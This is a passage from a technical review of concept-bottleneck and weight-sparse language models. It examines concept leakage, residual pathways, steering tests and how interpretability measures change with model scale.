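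A language model with a concept module has both problems, because no library of 33,732 topics and tones determines the next word of a text, and the output head is linear. In a review, for example, the concepts might be Praise and Negation, and the next word either "recommended" or "avoid". "Good" and "not bad" both call for "recommended", while "bad" and "not good" call for "avoid". Adding a fixed effect for Praise to a fixed effect for Negation can't give the right answer in all four cases, so the transformer has to work out the combination and pass it to the head in some other way. The linear head makes each concept's contribution exact, but it also means the network can predict better by putting more into the activations than the names describe.

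The number of concepts may matter as well, but the evidence is weaker. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate leakage by training two classifiers to predict the output, one from the true labels alone and one from the labels and the activations together:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | c, ĉ)

If activations improve the predictions of a classifier that already has the concept labels, they contain information beyond those labels. Makonnen and colleagues used this test to estimate leakage in artificial data with 30 built-in leakage levels, and the estimates mostly fell as the built-in leakage did. The estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200, which the researchers suggest may be due to the smaller bottleneck. But a formula produced these activations, not a trained network, so the difference could come from the estimator.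 The researchers also trained real bottleneck models in a preliminary experiment, and leakage again fell as the concept loss was given more weight.

Machine-made labels add another difficulty. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested image classifiers that learned concepts from labels made by a vision-language model instead of human experts. The model's labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts', and concepts that scored well on accuracy did not reliably score well on leakage and related measures. Guide Labs' labels also come from a model, though they describe text rather than images.

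None of these experiments tests whether larger networks leak more. Parisini and colleagues varied the supervision, the units, the set of concepts and the head, but deliberately used concept encoders that were adequate for the task. In a language model, the encoder is the transformer, which grows as the model scales. A larger transformer can match the labels more closely, which should reduce leakage. But it also learns more features of the text that no concept in a fixed library describes, so there is more information that could leak. Which effect is stronger is an open question, and leakage could rise with size even as every detection score improves.

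### The case for tolerating leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts will predict badly, and few people will use it. The aim should be "benign" leakage, where the extra information makes up for what the concepts leave out, and the information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that a user changes when editing that concept.

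To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures how well the model predicts when the true labels replace all its concept activations. The main example is a bird classifier with only 22 of the dataset's 112 concepts and 500 additional units without names. The comparison model has the same 22 concepts and no other units, and its head learned only from true labels:

| | With 500 unnamed units | Named concepts only |
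|---|---|---|
| Concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy in naming the species | 73.3% | 47.6% |

Correcting the concepts by hand improved the leaky model's accuracy, so the named units were still useful despite the unnamed ones. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five units with the largest weights for each species in the leaky model and the comparison model. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 shared by two copies of the comparison model trained from different random starting points. Leaky models without the additional loss shared only 2.01 with the comparison model and hardly responded to corrections.

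This is good evidence that a side channel doesn't have to disable the named concepts, provided that training makes the head use true labels. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer, because the leaky model identifies about 26 more birds in every hundred correctly and its named concepts can't account for that difference. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage gives an equally partial one with worse predictions.

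The additional loss closely resembles Guide Labs' teacher forcing, which also makes the output head predict from true labels on some training steps. The bird experiment is therefore a reason to expect teacher forcing to matter a great deal.

### Extra information in the known activations

Steerling-8B's known concepts leave ample room for leakage. By the end of training, the model uses at most 32 of its 33,732 known concepts for each token. There are about 2³⁶⁴ ways to choose 32 of them, so the choice alone could carry about 364 bits, while picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits. Rounding the activations would not prevent leakage, because even if each one were only on or off, the pattern could encode the next token many times over.

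The concept loss limits this by penalising a concept for switching on where it has no label. The strength of the penalty depends on whether the loss is a sum or an average over concepts, and the two versions of the 2026 report differ on this. With a sum, wrongly giving a single concept a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss. With an average, as in the August version, it adds 0.69 ÷ 33,732, or about 0.00002. The language-modelling loss of Steerling-8B is 2.72, so with an average, even a tiny improvement in prediction could outweigh the penalty for a false activation. The AUC of 96.2 per cent shows that the concept loss was strong enough to train the model to rank passages, but not that it kept other information out of the concepts.

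Teacher forcing is the main protection, because a true label carries no extra information. Guide Labs tested it in small ablation runs. In one run, the share of steps with true labels fell from 1 to 0.5 and stayed there. In the other, it fell to 0, so the head ended up using only the module's own activations. Concept alignment rose to about 3.7 in the first run and leveled off near 2.6 in the second. Held-out loss and both capability benchmarks were the same in both runs.

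A model can therefore lose much of the connection between its concepts and their words without predicting any worse, so the loss would not have shown up in benchmark scores alone.

Leakage is a plausible explanation for poor alignment. If the head learns from activations that carry other information, it adjusts each embedding to fit that information instead of the concept's name. But alignment does not measure leakage, and a simpler explanation is that the embeddings may receive too little training signal. A true label switches the concept fully on at every token in the chunk, while the module's own activations may be high at only a few tokens, or at none early in training. Steerling-8B's second training stage is consistent with both explanations. It phased out the true labels, yet alignment held at 3.77, so true labels seem to matter most when the embeddings are first learned.

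None of Guide Labs' seven measures tests for leakage directly. The method of Makonnen and colleagues could, but it needs a correct label for each activation. If each label covers a whole chunk of text, an activation that correctly marks which words concern dessert would count as leakage, because it carries more information than the label. Guide Labs' 400-million-token steering dataset has labels for individual words, so it would be a good dataset to try the method on.

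### Information in the discovered concepts

A network with unnamed units can use them to carry information that might otherwise be hidden in the named concepts. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model that relies too heavily on these units bypasses its named concepts and becomes equivalent to one trained without concepts.

Guide Labs' reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce everything in the hidden state that the named concepts do not supply. If the named concepts' embeddings shrank to almost nothing, the discovered concepts could reproduce the whole hidden state. The reconstruction loss would then be zero and concept contribution nearly 1, even though the named concepts explained almost nothing. The independence loss wouldn't prevent this, because it penalises the discovered concepts only for duplicating what the named concepts supply, and there would be almost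 nothing to duplicate.

How much of a prediction the discovered concepts can account for depends on how Guide Labs stores their embeddings. In the storage ablation, concept contribution was about 0.90 with a full table and about 0.80 with the compressed version that Steerling-8B uses. Held-out loss and benchmark scores were the same either way, and Guide Labs judged the saving in parameters worth the lower contribution.

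The compressed version has 256 dimensions, a ninth of the 2,304 in the ablation models, and what no longer fits goes into the residual. In another run, Guide Labs raised the number of discovered concepts from three times the number of known concepts to five times, and contribution did not change measurably. The limit seems to be the number of dimensions that the discovered concepts can reach, and adding more concepts within the same dimensions doesn't raise that number.

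A contribution of 0.90 is not obviously better than 0.80 here, because the difference is information that moved from the residual to discovered concepts, which are also unnamed. Discovered concepts do have some advantage, since a researcher can look at the passages that activate one and try to name it, and can steer the model with it. Until someone does this, a discovered concept explains no more than the residual.

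### The residual lets everything through

The residual is the most direct way around the concepts. It equals h − k̂ − û, and the module adds it back:

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

The known and discovered parts cancel, whatever they are. In the toy model from the first section, Dessert had an activation of 0.9 and the logit of "cream" was 5. If the module had missed the concept and given it an activation of 0.1, the contributions would have been:

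| Part | Adds to "cream", Dessert at 0.9 | Adds to "cream", Dessert at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dessert | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Female | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Discovered concept | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Residual | −0.7 | 4.1 |
| Total | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The prediction is the same because the residual makes up for the mistake. As long as nobody edits a concept, an engineer could remove the whole module from the finished model, connect the transformer directly to the output head and get identical text. The sum doesn't limit what information reaches the output head, so Guide Labs' statement that the architecture "forces every prediction to pass through an additive concept representation" is true only of the notation.

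The cancellation affects training too. Raising a number in the Dessert embedding raises the known part and lowers the residual by the same amount, so the prediction and the language-modelling loss stay the same. The loss can therefore train the embeddings only where something breaks the cancellation. Dropout does this when it deletes the residual. The cancellation can also break where true labels replace the activations, or if the software treats the residual as a constant when it calculates the training updates.

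Of the training pressures in the main run, only teacher forcing specifically rewards the model for predicting through the named concepts. Deleting the residual makes the model rely on the known and discovered parts together, but it can do this using the discovered part alone. The reconstruction loss moves information into the discovered part. Guide Labs also deleted the known part 10 per cent of the time during the main run, which trains the model to predict without its named concepts.

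Removing the residual would close this route, and Guide Labs tested this in an ablation. The model's held-out loss was higher from the first training tokens and stayed higher. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage, levelled off at about 31 per cent, against 36 per cent with the residual. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so removing the residual cut the model's advantage over guessing by almost half. Its concept contribution was 1, the maximum, only because there was no residual to count.

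This result is hard to reconcile with that of Ismail and colleagues, who in December 2025 trained models without a separate residual and found almost no loss in accuracy. The difference may come from how the discovered concepts were stored. The ablation confined them to 256 dimensions, so without a residual the model had no unnamed way to carry information in the remaining dimensions. If the December models gave each discovered concept a full embedding, those concepts could have taken over the residual's role. The concept layer would then have constrained the models very little, which would explain why they lost almost no accuracy.

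### Removing the residual after training

In February 2026, Guide Labs reported the concept contribution of over 84 per cent and also found that deleting the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. At first sight this contradicts the ablation, in which the model needed its residual.

Both can be true, because deleting the residual from a trained model is different from training without one. Concept activations are unreliable early in training. A model without a residual has to predict using only them anyway, while a model with one can learn to predict first and rely more on the concepts later. Dropout also regularly deleted Steerling-8B's residual during training, so by the end the known and discovered parts could predict without it. This is probably the main reason, though Guide Labs hasn't tested it separately.

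The length of training may have contributed. Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and the ablation models on about 30 billion at most, so Steerling-8B's concepts had far longer to take on more of the prediction. The ablation model without a residual showed no sign of catching up, but its run was short.

A small experiment could separate these explanations. Guide Labs could take the ablation model that trained with a residual, remove the residual and run HellaSwag again. If accuracy stayed near 36 per cent, small models would need the residual to learn well, but not once trained. If accuracy fell to 31 per cent or lower, longer training or the larger model would more likely explain Steerling-8B's good result.

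The February test shows that the finished model keeps most of its benchmark performance without its residual. Guide Labs concludes that the model relies mostly on concepts, "both supervised or discovered". But the discovered concepts stayed in place throughout, so the test doesn't show how much the model relies on the named ones. Deleting the named concepts instead would be more informative, but dropout has prepared the model for that as well, so it might also reduce performance only slightly. In that case the model would hold the same information in several places, and a small loss after deleting any one of them would not show where the prediction normally comes from. Keeping only the named concepts would show how much they can do alone.

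### Does training only improve the readout?

A network trained on an interpretability measure may learn to display the right concepts while still predicting as it would have without that training. The more successful the training, the less informative the measure becomes. The two perfect classifiers of 3D shapes show that this can happen, since their concept scores did not show that one of them was using its concepts for something else.

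Guide Labs has a serious reply, because an activation in its design is part of the calculation that produces the logit, unlike the output of a probe. Guide Labs requires an explanation to predict the effect of an edit before anyone makes it, and for a sum of concepts that prediction has no error. In the toy model, a full activation of Dessert adds 6 to the logit of "cream". Lowering the activation from 0.9 to 0.4 therefore lowers the logit by exactly 3 if everything else stays fixed, which could not happen if the displayed activation were false.

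But exactness comes from the arithmetic and would hold for any concepts. Someone could add a Contract law unit to the toy model with a made-up embedding of (5, 5) and activation of 0.3. It would add 3 to "cream" and the residual would fall by 3, so the breakdown would still be exact. Switching the unit off with the residual held fixed would lower the logit by exactly 3, as predicted, so a module with random numbers in it passes this test as well as a trained one does.

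The exact sum does not guarantee a small residual or concept names that fit, so training has to produce both. Guide Labs warns that if the residual dominates, the breakdown becomes "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". It also uses the sports example to show that an explanation can correctly predict the effect of an edit even when the concept's name is incomplete. Guide Labs calls such an explanation causally faithful but not semantically faithful.

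The reply also concerns edits to the module, while people usually ask about changes to the text. For example, they might ask whether the model would have written "cream" if the passage had not been about dessert. With a different passage, the transformer would compute a different hidden state, and the Dessert activation, the discovered concepts and the residual would all change together. The exact figure for Dessert therefore doesn't predict what the model would write.

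The experiment by Parisini and colleagues suggests a way to test whether any of this gets worse with size. Guide Labs could take its finished models, delete the residual, replace the known activations with true labels and measure how much the language-modelling loss rises. Some rise is inevitable because chunk labels don't show which words a concept applies to, but the models could still be compared because they would all use the same labels. If the loss rose more in larger models trained on the same amount of text, they would be relying more on information that the names don't describe. Guide Labs' training code already includes both operations, so the test would need no new models.

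## Other designs that build interpretability in

The size comparisons so far all come from Guide Labs, so they may reflect one company's architecture more than concept layers in general. Other researchers have built interpretability into models in different ways, but few have trained the same design at several sizes. Madsen and colleagues point out that earlier scaling research on interpretability mostly enlarged the tool for inspecting a model and left the model unchanged.

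The best comparisons are protein models with a concept layer and transformers whose weights are mostly zero. The protein models lost little capability across a wide range of sizes. The transformers became easier to interpret as they grew wider, but only when the number of nonzero weights stayed the same.

### Protein models with a concept layer

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model predicts missing amino acids much as Steerling-8B predicts missing words. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) added a layer in which each neuron stands for one concept, meaning a property of the protein. A linear map connects these concepts to the predicted amino acids, so a designer can change a concept's value and have the model generate a protein to match. The models had over 700 concepts and came in sizes of 24 million,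 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters.

The concept layer did not significantly raise perplexity, a measure of prediction error roughly equal to the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. In more than 80 tests of control, changing a concept's value shifted the corresponding property about three times as far as rival methods did, and control accuracy was 16 per cent higher.

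The threefold advantage is weak evidence about how size affects control, even though the largest model is 125 times the size of the smallest, because the concept models were compared with rivals of the same size. If the small concept model shifted a property by 6 units and its rival by 2, while the large ones shifted it by 3 and 1, the advantage would be threefold at both sizes even though control had halved.

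The protein models avoid one weakness of Guide Labs' later scaling study, where the concept module made up most of the smallest models. If each of 700 concepts had an embedding of 1,000 numbers, the embeddings would have 0.7 million parameters, or 3 per cent of the smallest protein model. Labels can also be more reliable for proteins than for text, since software can calculate some properties, such as a protein's weight, directly from the chain.

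Token control would mean little here because there are only about 20 amino acids. The ten that a concept makes most likely would hold at least half the probability even if all were equally likely. This work is also not independent confirmation of Guide Labs' results, because two of the researchers, Aya Ismail and Julius Adebayo, later co-wrote the company's December 2025 report.

### Adding a concept layer to a pretrained model

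Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, add a concept layer to a pretrained language model and call the result CB-LLM. Their main version for generating text uses Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

In CB-LLM, the hidden state feeds two parallel layers. One has a neuron for each named concept, and training matches these neurons to concept labels. The other is unlabelled and carries the other information needed to generate text. A final linear layer turns both sets of activations into logits. Training also penalises the weights that connect concepts to words, which pushes many of them towards zero, so each concept affects fewer words. CB-LLM is therefore trained for something close to token control, unlike the main runs of Guide Labs' models.

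Because the unlabelled layer can carry the concepts too, the model could come to ignore the named neurons. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train a small linear classifier to recognise the concept from the unlabelled layer alone. At the same time, they train the unlabelled layer to make the classifier give every concept the same probability. The loss for the layer is

L = Σ p ln p

where p is the classifier's probability for each concept. With four concepts, the loss is 0 if the classifier is certain and −1.39 if it finds all four equally likely. Lowering the loss therefore removes the information that the classifier relies on.

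This adversarial training has an advantage over Guide Labs' independence loss, which a model can lower just by shrinking its activations. Under adversarial training, shrinking them would reduce the classifier's accuracy only temporarily, since the classifier can enlarge its weights to compensate. But a layer can learn to keep the particular classifier it trained against from detecting a concept, and still contain that concept in another form. Training a new classifier on the finished layer would show whether the information was gone.

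To test steering, Sun and colleagues set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, and had the model write from an empty prompt. Another classifier then checked whether the text matched the concept. All figures in this table are percentages, and "adversarial" refers to the training against the classifier:

| Texts | Concepts | Detection, adversarial | Detection, ordinary | Steering, adversarial | Steering, ordinary | Steering by chance |
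|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 82 | 57 | 50 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 95 | 69 | 50 |
| News | 4 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 85 | 52 | 25 |
| Encyclopaedia entries | 14 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 76 | 21 | 7 |

Detection is almost the same in both versions, but steering is very different. On the encyclopaedia entries, both models detect the topic more than 99 per cent of the time, but the ordinary one writes about the requested topic only 21 per cent of the time. Detection could therefore stay flat as models grow even if the concepts came to affect the text much more or much less.

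Without adversarial training, steering succeeded at close to the chance rate on film reviews, but at two to three times that rate on news and encyclopaedia texts. Sun and colleagues describe it as close to random, which is fair only for the film reviews. The model without this training still used its concept neurons, but not enough for reliable control.

Adversarial training raised the perplexity of the generated text from 59 to 116 on the film reviews, a sign of less fluent writing. The increase was small on the other three datasets.

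Sun and colleagues made the comparison with and without adversarial training at only one size, 8 billion parameters. A larger model might hide concept information from the classifier more easily, and their experiment can't rule this out. They did build the full version on two other pretrained models. These are the averages over the four datasets, in per cent:

| Pretrained model | Detection | Steering |
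|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96.7 | 78.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 97.1 | 84.5 |
| Llama2-13B | 97.2 | 89.5 |

Steering improves with size in this table, but the three models are weak evidence of a trend because their sizes differ by less than a factor of two and they come from different families. For example, Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly seven times as much text as Llama 2, and Mistral-7B comes from another company. The results show that the method works on several models and give no sign of a decline with size.

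The version of CB-LLM that classifies text has a separate problem with its concept labels. Software scores how closely each review matches each concept, then sets the score to zero if the concept and the review belong to different classes. "Overpriced" belongs to the negative class, so a positive review that complains about the price gets a zero for it. This correction raised classification accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, partly by adding information about the correct class to the concept labels. The "overpriced" neuron therefore learns to detect expensive places that the reviewer disliked, so its name does not quite match what it detects.

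When Sun and colleagues switched off the neuron for this concept, the predicted sentiment of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model judged that 79 per cent of these reviews complained about prices. In the remaining 564, either that model failed to detect the complaint or the neuron was responding to some other sign of a bad review.

### When the detector is satisfied but the text is not

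A user can steer a single concept by raising one number, but steering is harder to set up when several attributes must hold at once and each is represented by many numbers. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) studies a model of this kind. An encoder turns a text into a code with 32 numbers per attribute, and a classifier predicts each attribute from its part of the code. A second module uses the code to modify every layer of the language model that generates the text.

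During training, the code comes from an existing text. A user who wants a new text has only a list of attributes, such as a positive review of a Mexican restaurant in the past tense, and needs a code that matches them. One way to find it is to adjust the numbers in the code until the classifiers detect the right attributes. Bing and Shao compared this with a simpler method, in which a small network learns the average code for each combination of attributes.

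They tested both on restaurant reviews with four attributes. Three have two possible values and the fourth, cuisine, has five, so guessing gives an average accuracy of (50 + 50 + 20 + 50) ÷ 4 = 42.5 per cent.

| Language model | Parameters | Code that satisfies the classifiers | Average code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 43.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 46.9% | 61.5% |
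| LLaMA-3.2 | 1 billion | 41.5% | 76.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.5 billion | 45.3% | 64.2% |

Codes that satisfied the classifiers gave almost no control at any size. Bing and Shao found that these codes lay three to seven times as far from the training codes as working codes did, so the language model had never learned to respond to them. In LLaMA-3.2, they changed the hidden states about 40 times as strongly as normal codes, and the text became repetitive or drifted off topic. In the smallest GPT-2, they changed the hidden states only 2.7 times as strongly, but control was no better. Keeping the codes closer to the training range raised accuracy to 50–60 per cent, still below that of the average codes.

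Steering works in CB-LLM even though it sets a neuron to 100, which may also be far outside the neuron's usual range. This is probably because the concept enters at the last linear layer, where an excessive value only raises the logits of the same words further. In Bing and Shao's model, the concept enters at every layer, and each layer can amplify the distortion from the one before. Steerling-8B also steers with injections inside the transformer, so it may have the same problem.

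The average code worked better in the larger GPT-2 than in the smaller one, but it's hard to call this a trend. The scores in the last column come from one random seed and a single combination of attributes that Bing and Shao left out of training. The other two models belong to different families, and Qwen-2.5 needed a different module to insert the code. As with CB-LLM, the results don't suggest that control gets worse with size, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

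### A constraint that a later layer undid

The designs so far make one part of the model readable. Others try to make the neurons throughout the network easier to interpret, without naming any concepts in advance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe an early attempt called SoLU. It replaces the usual function that computes a neuron's output with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

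output = input × the neuron's softmax share

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If one has an input of 4 and the rest 0, that neuron outputs 3.79. If two have an input of 1 and the rest 0, those two output only 0.37 each. The function therefore strongly favours using one neuron for a concept over spreading it across several.

Layer normalisation, the next step in the network, rescales the outputs to a standard size. The active outputs become 1.73 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a tenfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. Barez and colleagues report that SoLU produced more neurons with a single readable meaning. But many weaker neurons still held mixtures of concepts, and normalisation could amplify them again, an effect known as smuggling.

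People worry about this kind of workaround in larger models. It happened because the constraint applied at one point and the network could undo it at the next. Barez and colleagues see the workaround as a reason to constrain the whole network.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built interpretability in by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They reduced the share they kept during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model can't easily spread a concept across many neurons.

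These models have no named concepts, so concept detection and token control don't apply. Gao and colleagues instead measured how much of the network a simple task requires. They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible completions. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, which they call a circuit. The search freezes as many neurons and channels as possible at their average activation, so they carry no information about the particular input. The circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 per cent for the correct completion. The score is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, in the circuit, and a lower score is better.

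The circuit for quotation marks has just 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to read its type. The model then predicts the matching mark.

On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss on Python code. Gao and colleagues also checked that the model depended on them. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on its task. This is a stronger test than concept detection, because a circuit that contained the right information but didn't affect the model's output would fail it.

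The researchers also checked their account of the circuit for closing nested lists by using it to predict mistakes. An attention head in the circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so they reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model lose track of the nesting. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

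However, a larger model could become unreadable on one kind of task with little effect on the score, because the score is a geometric mean over the 20 tasks. If the circuit for a single task became 100 times as large, the mean would rise by only 26 per cent.

### What happened with size

Gao and colleagues changed the total size, the number of nonzero weights and the amount of training text separately:

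| Change | Prediction of Python code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| More nonzero weights, same total size | Better | Larger |
| Wider model, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training tokens | Better | Usually larger |

Whether a larger model is easier to interpret therefore depends on how it is enlarged. Adding nonzero weights makes the model more capable but harder to interpret, which is the usual concern about scaling, while adding width with the number of nonzero weights held fixed improves both capability and interpretability.

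The second result has a simple explanation. For example, a network with 1,000 neurons and 100,000 nonzero connections has 100 connections per neuron, while one with 4,000 neurons and the same number of connections has only 25 per neuron. A concept that had to share a neuron in the smaller network can have its own in the larger one, with fewer connections leading in and out of it.

The wider network can do anything the smaller one can, because it could copy the smaller one and leave the extra neurons unused. It also has more choice about where to put its connections, and their positions carry information. If 1 weight in 10 is nonzero, specifying which ones takes about 4.7 bits per nonzero weight. If 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, it takes about 11.4 bits. So the same number of nonzero weights can represent more complicated computations when spread over a wider network.

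The wider model had more room for a limited amount of structure, as with Guide Labs' fixed concept library, so this result doesn't show that a model stays interpretable when that structure grows along with the model.

More training text improved concept alignment in Guide Labs' models but usually enlarged the circuits in OpenAI's. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the measures are very different. Longer training could make the words most associated with a concept fit its name better and also lead the network to use more parts for each task. Still, more data does not always make models more interpretable, even when they are built to be interpretable.

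### How far weight sparsity can go

Gao and colleagues write that keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters "remains a challenge". Widening the models helps but does not remove this limit, partly because training wide models takes a lot of compute. At a density of 1 in 1,000, a model with 20 million nonzero weights has 20 billion weights in total.

Computer chips are much better at multiplying full tables of numbers than at skipping scattered zeros, so the zeros save little work. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same capability. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap, but they don't expect sparse models to rival the most capable models. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to learn what to look for in larger ordinary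 models.

Harder tasks also produce circuits with more connections. The components for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that someone could probably understand them without knowing the task in advance. The main channels for nested lists have 283, and other components in the same computation add 1,217. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they had picked those three because they looked simple. So even if circuits for these 20 tasks kept shrinking in wider models, circuits for the more complex tasks that larger models can do might still be too big to understand.

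In a follow-up, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), researchers trained models with about 416 million parameters to choose steps in mathematical proofs, at five levels of sparsity ranging from no forced zeros to 90 per cent zeros. Their main comparison kept the total size fixed, so it tests the effect of sparsity, not scale. At 90 per cent, about 42 million nonzero weights remain, which is already in the range that Gao and colleagues found difficult.

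### Reading individual weights

A small circuit shows that a model does one task with few parts, but not what else those parts do. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tested single weights across all kinds of text in a model's training data.

They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed rules for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired. They also restored it everywhere else, which should repair almost nothing. The score is the lower of two numbers:

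score = min(share repaired where the rule applies, 1 − share repaired elsewhere)

If a rule repairs 80 per cent of the damage where it applies and 10 per cent elsewhere, the score is min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes rules too broad to be informative. The strictest version of the test requires the rule to hold reliably across ten samples of new text.

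| Model | Passed on one sample of new text | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights only, since a zero weight has no effect to explain. The two models trained on stories have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison, and between them sparsity raised the reliable share about sixfold. This supports the claim that sparse training makes a network easier to interpret on more than a few chosen tasks.

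In the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no short description that held up reliably. Some of these weights barely affect the model, but even among the nonzero weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter had a reliable short description.

The four models differ in size, training text and method, so the table can't show how the share changes as a sparse model grows. A good next step would be to run the same test on OpenAI's sparse models, which have published weights and come in different widths. If the explanation for the smaller circuits is right, the share of readable weights should rise with width when the number of nonzero weights stays the same.

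## Ordinary language models compared across sizes

Developers train most language models only to predict text, without concept labels or a limit on nonzero weights. Larger models of this kind seem to contain more interpretable structure, and some of it is cleaner, but it may make up a smaller share of the model. The most direct evidence comes from *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), which compares single neurons across four families of language models.

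### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Every layer of a transformer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number (its activation) from the hidden state, then adds a fixed list of d numbers, multiplied by that activation, to the hidden state. This list works like a concept's embedding in Guide Labs' module, except that nobody has named it.

Dravid and colleagues looked for neurons that appear in more than one model. If two separately trained networks both have a neuron that responds to the same words, it probably reflects something in the language rather than an accident of one training run. The researchers ran about 10 million tokens of text through both models and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model.

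The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, always in groups of similar size. They ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or from 40,000 to 2 million neurons.

This method needs neither concept labels nor a judge, so it avoids most of the measurement problems of concept layers. But a match is only indirect evidence that a neuron is readable. Two networks could share a neuron that no one can describe, and a clear concept spread over five neurons might produce no match.

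### More matches, but a smaller share

The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons N:

matched neurons = c × N^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 in every comparison, and the curves fitted closely (R² of about 0.99). At these exponents, a model with fifty times as many neurons has 7 to 15 times as many matches, so the matched share falls to between a seventh and a third of its original value.

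Larger networks have more candidates for matching, so some of the growth in matches might come from chance. To check this, Dravid and colleagues repeated the procedure on untrained networks and found few matches and no consistent trend with size. They also scrambled the order of one model's activations so that they no longer corresponded to the same words as the other model's, which left only 20 to 100 matches.

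The families also differ in their training text, so the researchers ran a cleaner comparison within Pythia. They matched two training runs of the same model at each of five sizes, after equal amounts of text:

| Parameters | Neurons | Matched after 2 billion tokens | Matched after 300 billion tokens | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 254 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 630 | 778 | 12.7% |
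| 70 million | 12,288 | 417 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 5,192 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 9,770 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The final exponent is 0.68, so the pattern doesn't depend on larger models having seen more text. Training data had a less regular effect. In the two largest models, the number of matches fell by 39 and 47 per cent between the second and last columns of counts. Most of the change came before about 50 billion tokens, and the counts hardly changed after that. The largest model in this test has 410 million parameters, so the evidence for larger models still comes from comparisons between families.

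### What matched neurons do to the vocabulary

To see which words a neuron favours, Dravid and colleagues compared its output list with W(y), the list that the output head stores for each token y. They used cosine similarity, which is the usual sum of products divided by the lengths of both lists. They then measured how unevenly each neuron's similarities were distributed over the vocabulary:

excess kurtosis = (average of z⁴) − 3

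Here z is how many standard deviations a token's similarity lies from the average. A neuron whose similarities follow a bell curve scores 0. A neuron scores far above 0 if its similarities are ordinary for most tokens and very high for a few, because the fourth power magnifies extreme values.

This is the closest counterpart to token control, with the advantage that cosine similarity removes the effect of an embedding's length.

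The average score of matched neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, while that of other neurons stayed near zero. So the matched neurons' influence became more concentrated as the models grew, rather than spreading over unrelated words.

Part of the rise could come from wider hidden states alone. Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.3 with ten tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000, and a random similarity with the rest, typically about 1/√d in size, where d is the hidden-state width. The excess kurtosis is about 1.5 at width 1,024 and about 23 at width 4,096, although the neuron is no better aligned with its ten tokens. The neuron's influence does become more concentrated, because unrelated tokens receive less of it, but this can happen without the model learning a more precise neuron.

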